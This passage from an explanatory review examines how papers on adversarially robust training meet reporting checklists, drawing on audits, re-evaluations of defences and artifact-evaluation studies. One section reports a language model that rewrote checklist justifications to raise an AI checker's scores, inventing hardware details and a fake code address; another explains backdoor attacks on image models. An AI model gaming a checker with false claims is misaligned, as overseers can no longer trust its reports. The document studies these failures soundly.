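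The baseline needs repeated runs too. Authors often save money by copying its accuracy from an earlier paper, which usually gives one figure. In the half-point example, comparing five runs of the new method with a single copied baseline run gives an interval of ±0.91 for the difference. Running each method three times narrows the interval to ±0.68 and takes only one more training run.

Large gains need fewer training runs to support them. Wang, Wang and Qian (2025), in *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, answered "no" to AAAI's questions on measures of variation and statistical tests, but on ImageNet their method beat the next best by more than five points under each of seven attacks. The variation usually reported between seeds is too small to reverse that ranking.

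If authors can't do a second training run, they can say that they trained the model once and limit their claim to that model. They can report that the checkpoint has 55.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but they would need more seeds to claim that their method improves robustness by half a point. A RobustBench entry likewise gives the score of one checkpoint, which is what someone who wants to use that model needs. It doesn't show what the training method achieves on average, and the team may have submitted the best of several runs.

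## Which items authors skip

Authors can skip a checklist item by leaving it out without comment, answering "Yes" when their paper doesn't meet it, or marking it "N/A" when it applies. A "No" with a reason, such as AdvAD's answer on error bars, also leaves the item unmet, but readers can see what is missing.

"N/A" answers on a conference's forms are easy to count, but finding an omission requires comparing the paper with the whole checklist, and catching a false "Yes" requires reading the paper closely or running its code. Reporting rates based on authors' own answers are therefore probably too high.

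Nobody seems to have published a count of how often papers on robust training skip each checklist item. The "methodology audit" in *Auto-ART*'s literature review covers only nine works, mostly on how to evaluate robustness, and doesn't measure how often other papers meet each item. The review is also unreliable on at least one figure, since it states that AutoAttack revealed overestimates of more than ten points "in most cases", whereas Croce and Hein found them in 20 of 58.

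The best available rates come from machine learning papers in general, security papers that use machine learning, and papers on a different type of defence.

### NeurIPS 2019

In 2019, everyone who submitted a paper to NeurIPS had to fill in a reproducibility checklist, and to fill it in again for the final version if the paper was accepted. They could answer "Yes", "No" or "not applicable" to each question and add a comment. Pineau and colleagues published results for the conference's 6,743 submissions.

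| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear description of the mathematical setting, algorithm or model | 97% of submissions answered "Yes" |
| Description of how the authors ran their experiments | 89% answered "Yes" |
| Clear definition of the measures or statistics | 87% answered "Yes" |
| Error bars | 36% answered "not applicable" |
| Code at submission | About 40% claimed to provide it |
| Code with the final version | 74.4% of accepted papers |

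The first item is easy to meet, since authors can hardly write a paper without describing their method. The figures also cover papers from all of machine learning, most of them unrelated to adversarial robustness.

Pineau and colleagues could compare authors' answers about code with what reviewers saw. At least one reviewer confirmed that code was there for 71.5% of the submissions whose authors said it was. No reviewer confirmed it for the remaining submissions, roughly 770. Some reviewers may have overlooked a link, so the share of false claims could be well below 28.5%.

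Confirmation also meant only that the code existed. Reviewers reported 5,298 times that a submission came with code. They looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases (43%) and found it useful in 1,315. Reviewers of submissions without code said 3,881 times that they would have liked some.

The rise from 40% of all submissions with code to 74.4% of accepted papers is partly due to timing. NeurIPS expected but did not require code for accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm, and only by the deadline for the final version. Authors from companies often left code out at first and added it after acceptance. Accepted papers may also have been more likely to have code from the start, because submissions with code tended to get higher scores from reviewers.

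When authors release their code late, reviewers can't try another attack on the defense before deciding whether to accept the paper. Critics can still do so afterwards, as Carlini did with Sabre, but by then a leading conference has accepted the paper.

Pineau and colleagues were surprised that authors claimed to define their statistics clearly in 87% of submissions but considered error bars not applicable in 36%. Theory papers can't account for all of the 36%, since theory was the main subject of only 9% of submissions. If 89% of submissions described how the experiments were run, then at least 25% (89 + 36 − 100), or about 1,700 papers, described experiments but had "not applicable" as the answer on error bars.

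Some of those answers may be right, because an exact algorithm gives the same result every time and an experiment may only illustrate a theorem. Neither reason applies to a new robust training method, whose results depend on the seed and on the test images. NeurIPS has since changed its form. Newer versions, such as the one in *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024), a paper on improving robustness with little computation, reserve "N/A" for papers without experiments, so anyone reporting experiments on a robust training method is now supposed to answer "Yes" or "No".

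Authors had little reason to worry about answering incorrectly. Only 34% of reviewers said the checklist answers were useful for evaluating the submission, and some had not read them. On many questions, papers with a "Yes" answer had a higher acceptance rate. This could be because better papers meet more items, but authors who notice the pattern have an incentive to answer "Yes" when in doubt. On some questions about figures and tables, "Not applicable" was also associated with higher acceptance. That association disappeared among papers whose reviewers had found the checklist useful, which might mean that these reviewers were less willing to accept that answer. Pineau and colleagues say their data could not show how accurate authors' answers were.

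### Security papers that use machine learning

Arp and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, assessed 30 papers by reading them instead of relying on authors' answers. The papers had appeared at the four leading security conferences in the previous ten years, on topics such as malware detection, network intrusion and online scams. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for ten common pitfalls, and a third helped settle disagreements. When the reviewers remained unsure, they gave the authors the benefit of the doubt.

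Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls. The most common, sampling bias (data that doesn't represent the real world), was at least partly present in 90%. Data snooping, in which a model benefits from information it should not have during training, affected 73%. More than half had an inappropriate threat model.

This last figure doesn't apply to papers on robust training. Arp and colleagues counted a threat model as inappropriate if the authors had not considered attacks on the learning system itself, such as altering malware until the detector misses it. Papers on robust training are about such attacks, so they can hardly make this mistake. When their threat models are faulty, it is more likely because they are vague about what the attacker knows or may change.

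Authors discussed the problem in only 22% of the cases where Arp and colleagues found a pitfall. The reviewers often could not tell whether authors had tuned their settings on the test data, because the papers didn't describe the settings or how the authors chose them. Readers of robust training papers have the same difficulty when a paper doesn't explain how the team picked its checkpoint.

The audit is small, and Arp and colleagues chose papers to cover a range of topics, not at random. Their judgements seem fairly reliable, though. The two reviewers of each paper mostly agreed before any discussion (0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement). Arp and colleagues also contacted 135 of the audited papers' authors. The 49 who replied all agreed that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, and they named 2.77 on average.

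*Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (Heye, Kindermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a larger audit of code by Olszewski and colleagues, who spent more than eight person-years checking 744 AI papers published at the same four conferences between 2013 and 2022. Only 298 of the papers (40%) came with artifacts, meaning code and related material. About 57% of those artifacts had setup instructions, and Olszewski and colleagues managed to run 46%. Only 20% of the code repositories they tested reproduced the results in the paper. If they tested all 298, that is about 60 papers, or 8% of the 744.

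Today's rate is probably higher than 40%, because the study goes back to 2013, when fewer researchers shared code. The share of released code that runs is more worrying, and it was even lower in *AutoAdvExBench*, at 22%, perhaps because Carlini and colleagues spent only a few hours on each paper. In both cases, many authors could truthfully have answered "Yes" to the question on code, even though their code was of little use to a critic.

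### Defences against backdoors

The closest comparison to robust training comes from *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), which reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors, nearly all from five AI conferences and four security conferences between 2018 and 2025. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model before or during training, for instance by adding a small sticker to some training images and changing their labels. The model then works normally except on images with the sticker. Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, but papers on defences against either appear at the same conferences and have to show that an attacker can't get around the defence.

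About 80% of the papers provide source code. About 58% consider an adaptive attacker, roughly 55% at the AI conferences and 67% at the security conferences. The difference may arise because security reviewers are more used to thinking about attackers who respond to a defence, although Abad and colleagues don't test this explanation.

The 58% includes every paper whose authors considered an adaptive attack, however weak the attack was. Abad and colleagues warn that testing against an adaptive attacker isn't enough to show that a defence works. They also write that researchers "almost never" test these defences against attackers who know about them, which is hard to reconcile with 58% unless they mean a stricter test. The designers of almost all the overrated defences that Tramèr and colleagues re-examined had also tried an adaptive attack, so the share of papers with an adequate one is probably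 well below 58%.

Many backdoor papers also leave out clean accuracy. Only about 48% of defence papers at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences report it, compared with 65% and 80% for the attack's success rate. This may be partly because some defences only flag suspicious images or models, so their papers report detection rates instead. Robust training always changes the model and is well known to reduce clean accuracy, so a much larger share of papers on robust training probably report it.

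Researchers in both fields also tend to test defences on small datasets, which "Yes" or "No" answers would not reveal. Over 73% of the backdoor defences used CIFAR-10 or MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), while about 20% used ImageNet. When Abad and colleagues retested a selection of the defences, most of those that did well on the small datasets failed on ImageNet. A paper can meet every item about code, settings and attacks even if its results hold for only one or two small datasets.

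### Three completed forms

The completed forms of three papers on robust training, each from a different checklist, show how authors handle individual items. The papers aren't a representative sample, so they can't show how common each problem is.

In *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2020) train a second network to produce the adversarial examples used in adversarial training. They write that they verified "all items listed" in the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues, but the appendix where they answer it skips one of the severe-flaw items, the release of code and trained models. In a first-page footnote, they promise code after acceptance but don't mention models.

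Jiang and colleagues' entry for the threat model describes their defence rather than the attacker. They write that the defence has no detector, no denoiser and no masked gradients, and that the model is unaware of the attack mechanism. Elsewhere in the paper, they state that it concerns ℓ∞ attacks, which gives part of the threat model.

The paper's sanity checks are better than those in many papers. It increases the budget until PGD succeeds on every image, and scales the step size with it. It also tries random search and an attack network trained against its own model. But it refers to the same plot for six different checks, which makes it hard to see which result supports which answer. To show that black-box attacks are weaker than white-box ones, it uses adversarial examples made on another model, a technique the paper itself describes as unstable and possibly unreliable.

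One result in another appendix also contradicts their answer that multi-step attacks beat one-step attacks. For a smaller version of the method on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 26.58% under one-step FGSM and 27.37% under 20-step PGD. The difference is small, and a third attack brought accuracy down to 23.14%, so the evaluation did not rely on PGD alone. Still, someone filling in the form with this table at hand would have had to mention the exception.

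*A2* (2022), a paper on a stronger automated attack for adversarial training, has a plainer example of a "Yes" that doesn't meet the item. Asked on the NeurIPS form whether they reported error bars, the authors answered "Yes" but added that they had omitted the standard deviations because they were "very small". By their own account, the answer should have been "No". Whether the deviations were small enough to leave out depends on the size of the claimed gain, so readers need the numbers to judge.

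The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues has a completed AAAI form, on which authors can also answer "partial" to many questions. Their method trains a network on one type of attack after another and uses a separate component to decide which part of the network should process each image. They answered "partial" to four items:

- the range of hyperparameter values they tried and how they chose the final ones;
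- the code for preparing the data;
- the source code for the experiments, in an appendix for reviewers;
- the hardware and software they used.

They also promised to publish all the source code with the paper. Reviewers learn more from these answers than they would have from a "Yes", because they know something is missing, though not what. The "no" answers on measures of variation and statistical tests are equally frank.

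The "yes" answer on the number of runs is doubtful. The main paper doesn't report how many runs are behind each result or mention a random seed. The information may be in the supplementary material, but the main paper refers readers there only for further results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

The paper's most serious gap concerns its attacks, which no question on the form covers. Wang and colleagues compared seven training methods on ImageNet after a sequence of five attacks and again after a sequence of seven. Both comparisons included FGSM and 20-step PGD at a budget of 8/255. After the shorter sequence, five of the methods, including their own, had lower accuracy under PGD than under FGSM, as expected. After the longer one, all seven had higher accuracy under PGD. Their own method scored 60.71% under FGSM and 62.83% under PGD, so on at least 2% of the images, FGSM fooled it and PGD did not.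 A working PGD attack on the finished model should have fooled it more often than FGSM did. The paper doesn't make clear which model the attacks targeted. Wang and colleagues may have created the attacked images in advance using a different model, but then neither figure would measure white-box robustness. The main paper also describes no attack aimed at the component that determines how each image is processed. The method's large lead over the next best one could therefore come from a faulty attack.

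| | Jiang and colleagues | *A2* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 2019 robustness list | NeurIPS | AAAI |
| Code | Left out of the answers; promised after acceptance | "Yes" | "Partial" for reviewers, "yes" on publication |
| Variation between runs | Not on the list | "Yes", but without the figures | "No" |
| Number of runs | Not on the list | No separate question | "Yes", but not in the main paper |
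| Threat model | Entry describes the defence instead | Not on the form | Not on the form |
| Sanity checks | Answered, with one exception overlooked | Not on the form | Not on the form; results fail one |

### From most to least often met

The table ranks the items using the rates above. Where no rate exists, the placing is an inference from indirect evidence.

| Rank | Item | Best available rate | How firm the placing is |
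|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Description of the method and experiments | 97% and 89% of NeurIPS 2019 submissions | Fairly firm for machine learning in general, but based on authors' own answers |
| 2 | Clean accuracy and perturbation budget | None for robust training | Weak |
| 3 | Some code | 74.4% of accepted NeurIPS 2019 papers, about 80% of backdoor defences | Fairly firm |
| 4 | Some adaptive attack | About 58% of backdoor defences | Moderate, from a related field |
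| 5 | Error bars of any kind | At most 64% of NeurIPS 2019 submissions | Moderate; could swap with rank 4 |
| 6 | Complete threat model | Fewer than half of 30 security papers | Weak, because those papers had other subjects |
| 7 | Code that others can run | 46% of released security artifacts, 22% of defence papers with code | Fairly firm that it is well below rank 3 |
| 8 | Checkpoint | None | Weak |
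| 9 | Sanity checks on the attack | None | Weak |
| 10 | Statistical test of the gain over several training runs | None | Weak |

Clean accuracy and the perturbation budget may well be the items that authors report most often. Croce and Hein could retest models from 35 papers at each paper's own budget, and RobustBench lists clean accuracy next to robust accuracy for every entry, so researchers are used to reporting both. The only reason for doubt is that backdoor papers often leave out clean accuracy.

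The 64% for error bars is an upper limit, because it excludes only the "not applicable" answers and still includes every "No" and every "Yes" like the one in *A2*. Error bars that show how much results vary between training runs must be even rarer.

The order of the last three items is little more than a guess. Checkpoints probably rank below code because Carlini and colleagues often found defence code without adequate instructions for training a new model, a problem that would matter less if the designers had released their trained model. Statistical tests are at the bottom partly because Pineau and colleagues cite earlier work which found that machine learning researchers seldom do statistical analysis.

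Several of these guesses would be fairly easy to replace with counts. Accepted NeurIPS papers include their completed checklists, so collecting the answers on code and error bars from robust training papers would mostly be clerical work. Sanity checks would take longer, because someone has to compare the attacks in each results table. Language models might help. Heye and colleagues built a tool that detects seven of the pitfalls described by Arp and colleagues, and report a score above 92% on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. But they tested it on the same 30 security papers, and the pitfalls did not include PGD doing worse than FGSM.

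## Whether checklists have made claims more reliable

A checklist can lead authors to report more, run better experiments, produce reproducible results, or make claims that survive stronger attacks. Readers of a robustness paper mostly care about the last of these, and the others don't guarantee it. For example, an author may report the number of PGD steps because a checklist requires it and still have used too few.

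*Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a study that is reproducible in principle, because its authors described or shared enough for others to repeat it, from one whose results other researchers have obtained again. There is much more evidence about what authors report than about whether their claims are reliable.

### Fuller reporting

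Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to a checklist used at four natural language processing (NLP) conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to complete the checklist to submit a paper, but they could answer "No" to any item.

To find out whether reporting had improved, Magnusson and colleagues compared the checklist answers for accepted papers with data from before the checklist. The earlier data came from a study in which researchers had read 50 papers from a 2018 conference and noted which items each one reported. Eight of the ten items in both datasets, including hyperparameters and summary statistics such as averages and error bars, were more common in the checklist answers.

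This comparison is weak because outsiders checked the 2018 papers, while authors answered for their own later papers. Magnusson and colleagues say the authors' answers probably overstate how much they reported. But they also point out a bias in the other direction, since the 2018 sample covered only papers with experimental results, to which these items are more relevant. That sample had only 50 papers, so the 95% margin of error for an item can be as large as 14 percentage points.

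Self-reported answers may overstate what papers include. At NeurIPS 2019, reviewers confirmed that code was present for only 71.5% of the submissions whose authors claimed to provide it. Suppose outsiders found an item in 50% of papers in 2018, and 60% of authors later claimed to include it. If only 71.5% of those claims were true, the real rate would be 43%, so the apparent increase would be a decrease. This correction may be too large for most items, because authors sometimes answer "Yes" on code when they only plan to release it, and they have less reason to answer early for, say, the number of parameters.

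Some authors probably didn't read the questions. In 664 submissions (6.4%), they answered "Yes" to every item, and Magnusson and colleagues suspect that they often did so to get through the form quickly. At each conference, these submissions had an acceptance rate 3 to 10 points below average. Wording also affected the answers. When the organisers of one conference replaced a technical question about expected performance with a simpler one about summary statistics, the share of "Yes" answers changed by 27 points in a year.

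After the initial increase, reporting seems to have levelled off. Apart from differences that the researchers attribute to changes in the form, no item's response rate varied by more than 6.6 points between conferences. However, the four conferences took place within about a year, which is too short to establish a trend. The initial increase happened between the 2018 papers and the first completed forms, and other things besides the checklist could also have changed in that time.

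A link to code is the checklist item that matters most to someone who wants to attack a defence. About 46% of submissions claimed to include one, and Magnusson and colleagues found no sign that this share grew during the study. Reviewers scored submissions with code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, the largest gap for any item. But submissions with and without code were accepted at nearly the same rate, so authors had little incentive to provide it.

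### Evidence from medicine

Medical and biological journals have used reporting checklists for longer than machine learning conferences have, and the 2019 NeurIPS checklist drew partly on *Nature*'s. Researchers in medicine and biology have also tested checklists with better methods.

CONSORT is a checklist for reports of randomised clinical trials. A 2012 Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. On 25 of 27 measures, reporting was more complete in journals that endorsed CONSORT, but only five of the differences were statistically significant. Journals also chose whether to endorse CONSORT, and those that did may have been stricter anyway.

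The *Nature* journals introduced their checklist for the life sciences in 2013. Macleod and colleagues (2019) compared papers from before and after then with similar papers from other publishers. The share of animal studies that reported all four main safeguards against bias, such as randomisation and blinding, rose from zero to about one in six. That share barely changed at the other publishers, which makes it more likely that the new policy caused the improvement.

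The only randomised trial of the three had the most discouraging result. In IICARus, Hair, Macleod and Sena (2019) randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts on animal research submitted to the journal *PLOS ONE*. For one group, the journal required authors to complete ARRIVE, a detailed checklist for animal studies. No paper in either group met every item, and reporting clearly improved on only one, the description of how the animals were kept (from 52.1% to 74.1%). Machine learning conference forms are similar, since authors complete them at submission and nobody systematically checks the answers. The trial is therefore a reason to doubt that such a form has much effect by itself, although animal and machine learning researchers may respond differently.

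### The spread of adaptive attacks

Practice has changed more in research on adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They credit "recent community efforts and guidelines" with a noticeable improvement in evaluations. Code also became easier to get. All thirteen defences they studied had source code that was public or available on request, whereas only four of the nine ICLR 2018 defences had complete public code.

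These estimates don't come from a survey of the whole literature. For 2017 and 2018, Tramèr and colleagues cite two papers that each broke a particular set of defences, and they give no count to support "nearly all". The change was probably real, because a rise from almost none to almost all is too large for the choice of papers alone to explain. But it may not extend to related fields, because only about 58% of the backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025 considered an adaptive attacker.

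Conference forms can't explain much of the shift towards testing with adaptive attacks, because the NeurIPS form has no question about them. The specialist guidelines are a more plausible cause, but they appeared alongside papers that broke one defence after another. A team that had seen other defences fail under adaptive attacks had good reason to try such an attack, whether or not it had read a checklist.

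The new practice did not make the claims accurate, because the designers of the thirteen defences had mostly used flawed adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues suspect this was partly because earlier papers on breaking defences usually presented only the final, successful attack. Readers could copy that attack but not see how its inventors had found it or what they had tried first. Tramèr and colleagues therefore described their whole process for each defence, including their initial guesses about its weaknesses. Authors can easily satisfy an item such as "perform an adaptive attack" with a poor attack, and designing a good one is a skill they have to learn.

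### An AI assistant for the NeurIPS form

Conferences could also try to make authors' answers more accurate. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested one way to do this at NeurIPS 2024. Authors could volunteer to upload their paper and completed checklist before the deadline. For each of the 15 questions, the language model GPT-4 compared the answer and its justification with the paper and suggested improvements, and reviewers did not see the results.

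The assistant received 234 submissions, some of them repeat versions of the same paper. For each one, it recommended improvements on at least 8 of the 15 questions. Of the 63 authors who answered surveys before and after using it, about 70% found it useful and a similar share planned to change something. Inaccurate feedback came up in 20 of the 52 survey responses that described problems, and excessive strictness in 14.

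Many of the changes authors made were to the checklist form and not to the research. Of the 35 responses that described specific changes, 14 were about giving better justifications for checklist answers and six were about adding details on experiments, data or computing. In 39 of the 40 cases where authors submitted a paper twice, they revised at least one justification, and more than half of the revised justifications at least doubled in length. Only three authors changed their answer on error bars from "No" to "Yes".

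Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show the assistant caused any improvement. The authors had volunteered, there was no control group, and people often revise a paper just before a deadline anyway. The assistant's rating also changed 19% of the time when authors resubmitted without changing an answer or its justification, although some of these authors may have edited the paper itself.

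A follow-up experiment tested how easily authors could game the assistant. A second language model used the assistant's feedback to rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions, with up to three attempts each, while the papers stayed the same. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false, and the assistant accepted one with an invented description of the hardware and another with a made-up web address for the code.

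The assistant in the trial didn't open links, but a newer model with internet access could, which would let it catch a fake address. It would still be checking answers to the NeurIPS questions, none of which are about attack strength. A more useful assistant for robustness papers would check the results table for signs of a failed attack, such as higher accuracy under PGD than under FGSM.

### Whether others can reproduce the results

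Some security conferences go further than a form and offer artifact evaluation. The main evidence on whether this helps comes from *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2023), the audit of machine learning papers at four leading security conferences mentioned in the previous section. When a paper didn't link to its code, the researchers searched for the title and checked the authors' websites. If the code didn't run at first, they spent up to an hour trying to fix it.

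The study found that 60% of the papers did not include code to run the experiments and 56% of the available artifacts did not run at all, so only about 18% of the papers had code that ran. The share of papers with code did not differ significantly before and after 2020, when the first of the four conferences introduced artifact evaluation. But artifacts that had been evaluated worked more often than those that had not.

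Later papers describe these findings in conflicting ways.

| Source | Artifacts that ran | Effect of artifact evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Olszewski and colleagues, the original | 44% | No significant change in availability, but evaluated artifacts work more often |
| Heye and colleagues | 46% | Not discussed |
| Keita and Homan | 44% | No significant improvement in availability or functionality |
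| Rani | Not given | Improves the success rate |

The disagreement about the effect matters more than the two-point difference in the first column, which may come from a different way of counting. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, extend the negative finding to functionality, which contradicts the original. Rani (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, mentions only the positive finding and treats it as an effect of the evaluation. The original supports a weaker claim, because authors choose whether to submit their code for evaluation, and those who do may have had better code to begin with.

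The finding on availability is also weak evidence about the effect of artifact evaluation. Only USENIX Security had an evaluation committee during the period studied. CCS added one in 2023, and NDSS and IEEE S&P still had none when the study appeared. The study tested for a difference between papers from before and after 2020 across all four conferences, so most of the later papers came from conferences without a committee. It also used a strict threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.005. For both reasons, it could easily have missed an improvement at one conference.

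A follow-up study, *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025), has a better design for this question. It examined 2,009 papers from four other security conferences between 2013 and 2023. Two of these, ACSAC and WiSec, had introduced artifact evaluation in 2017, and the other two had not. The table gives the share of each conference's artifacts that met two standards.

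| Conference | Artifact evaluation | Full description and instructions | Code designed to reproduce the paper's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACSAC | Since 2017 | 54% | 48% |
| WiSec | Since 2017 | 45% | 38% |
| EuroS&P | No | 31% | 31% |
| AsiaCCS | No | 18% | 26% |

The two conferences with committees did better on both measures. But Olszewski and colleagues conclude in this follow-up that a committee alone does not necessarily lead to more reproducible artifacts, because WiSec's results were broadly in line with the two conferences without one. ACSAC's committee evaluated more than 90% of its artifacts, and 40% of all its artifacts ran. Those the committee had evaluated were more likely to run than the others. So the benefit may depend on whether most authors take part, although ACSAC may also have differed from WiSec in other ways.

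Only 3.9% of the 2,009 papers had an artifact that reproduced the published results, even though the researchers counted any result within 10% of the original as a success and gave credit for reproducing part of a paper. Heye and colleagues report that a study of 1,487 software engineering artifacts from 2017 to 2022 found no significant improvement in their overall quality.

Released code may also matter less for some kinds of reproduction than reviewers assume. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) cites Raff's attempt to reproduce 255 machine learning papers, which found no significant relationship between releasing code and independent reproducibility. Raff tested whether someone could rebuild a method from the paper's description. A clear description can be enough for that, but it is not enough for attacking the exact model behind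 a robustness claim.

None of these studies tested whether the original experiments were sound. Olszewski and colleagues warn in a footnote that a reproducibility study will not detect bad code that leads to wrong claims. For example, a volunteer who ran Sabre's first evaluation code might well have awarded it a badge despite the bug.

### Whether claims survive stronger attacks

The most direct evidence would come from attacking defences published before and after the checklists and comparing how far their accuracy falls. Researchers have re-evaluated groups of defences several times, but the groups differ in important ways.

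| Re-evaluation | Targets | How the researchers chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 9 defences | Accepted at ICLR 2018, with a white-box claim but no proof | 7 broken, 6 of them completely |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 13 defences | Accepted at leading conferences, one for each idea | All 13 less robust than claimed |
| Croce and Hein, 2020 | 58 results | Designers' models, or new ones trained with released code | 57 below the published figure, 20 by more than ten points |
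| Carlini and colleagues, 2025 | 51 implementations | Code that still ran, with few near-duplicates | AI agents broke up to 37% |

The figures in the table's last column aren't comparable across years, so they can't show that defences got worse between 2018 and 2020 or much better by 2025. In 2018 and 2020, experts spent a long time on each defence, while the 2025 attacks came from AI agents that did worse than AutoAttack on at least one model. The 2025 collection also included defences from the previous ten years, so many of its targets were older than the checklists. Each team also counted success differently. The agents had to cut accuracy to less than half its clean value, whereas Croce and Hein recorded any drop.

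The re-evaluators also chose their own targets. Because Tramèr and colleagues picked one defence for each idea, their selection favours unusual designs over small variations on adversarial training, which are common in the literature and harder to break. The selection for the 2025 collection had a similar effect. So neither result shows how often ordinary papers on robust training overstate their claims.

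The results from Croce and Hein are the most informative for papers on robust training because they include many adversarially trained networks. The median drop of about four points for deterministic models is a useful baseline, but nobody seems to have repeated the evaluation on a comparable set of later papers, so it is unclear whether the typical overstatement has become smaller.

The guidelines haven't eliminated large errors. Five of the thirteen defences in the study by Tramèr and colleagues date from 2020, about a year after the 2019 checklist, and the robustness claimed for all five was too high. Sabre appeared in 2024 at a conference where reviewers specialise in security, yet its results failed two of the basic sanity checks. The advice that could have prevented these errors was already public. Recent re-evaluations of defences for language models found the same problem, with attacks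 tailored to a defence often succeeding where the original attacks had failed.

### Checklists or AutoAttack

Even if claims about robust training have become more accurate since 2020, the checklists may not be the reason. The robustness checklist and the first NeurIPS form appeared in 2019, and AutoAttack and RobustBench followed in 2020. A simple comparison of papers from before and after 2020 would not separate the effects of all four.

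AutoAttack can improve a claim more directly than a checklist can, because it fixes in advance most of the choices that a checklist leaves to authors, and RobustBench's organisers run it themselves. Using it to test an ordinary adversarially trained network removes most of the error that Croce and Hein found in earlier papers, even if the authors haven't read any guidelines.

The pattern of later failures also fits this explanation, although there are few cases. Checklist advice applies to all kinds of defences, so it should have improved claims for all of them, whereas AutoAttack should mostly have improved claims about the deterministic networks it tests well. Additional attacks barely change the published accuracy of leading models of this kind on RobustBench. The claim for Sabre, however, failed completely. Sabre filters its input before classification, and this kind of defence usually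 needs a custom attack.

However, Croce and Hein built AutoAttack with the 2019 advice in mind, and it follows several of the checklist's items, such as combining attacks with and without gradients. The guidelines may also have helped AutoAttack spread by encouraging reviewers to ask for stronger tests, though nobody has measured this influence.

Most likely, researchers worked out what a good evaluation needs, wrote it down as advice, and then automated the part that was easiest to standardise. The automated part, AutoAttack, probably did more than the written advice to make claims about ordinary robust networks accurate, but it did little for the other checklist items. AutoAttack results don't show whether a half-point gain would persist with new seeds, or whether the new method used more training data than the old one.

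### Intention and execution

Keita and Homan raise the more basic objection that a self-reported checklist "verifies intention, not execution", since someone who made up their results could still answer "Yes" to every question. They argue that artifact evaluation doesn't solve this problem, because it shows that the code can produce results, not that it produced the numbers in the paper.

They want conferences to require a signed record of each experiment. Their own tool, K-Veritas, runs alongside the training or evaluation program. It records the code, the printed results, and processor and graphics card use, then computes a digest, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. An outside server signs the digest with a key that the authors never see. Reviewers can then check the paper's numbers against the record. To invent a result, someone would have to run a real computation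 or tamper with the operating system, rather than just type a number.

Part of the evidence cited against checklists is weaker than it has been presented. A survey of 400 papers from AAAI and IJCAI found that none documented everything needed for reproduction, but it appeared in 2018, before NeurIPS and AAAI introduced their forms. It therefore helps explain why organisers might have wanted a checklist, but it can't show that checklists failed.

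The main reply to Keita and Homan is that forms are meant to help honest authors who forget things. Magnusson and colleagues describe the NLP checklist as a reminder of what to include, and Keita and Homan accept that better documentation standards help honest researchers avoid mistakes. In robustness research, the known failures look much more like mistakes than fraud. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defences of thirteen teams. Twelve of the teams accepted the results, and several had released the code that revealed the flaw.

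A signed record would not have corrected those mistakes. The imaginary team from the first section did run its weak attack and measure 60% accuracy, so it could get a valid signature for a figure that should be 35% or lower. Keita and Homan concede that a poorly controlled experiment with verified numbers "is still a poor experiment".

Signed records could still help with two problems in robust training. One is disputes like the one over Sabre, where outsiders could not tell which version of the code had produced the published figures. The other is selective reporting, which none of the current forms lets reviewers check for. K-Veritas logs every run started under it, including failed ones, and its final record shows how many runs there were and how many the authors kept. A team that trained five models and reported only the best would have to explain the other four, unless it had trained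 them without the tool.
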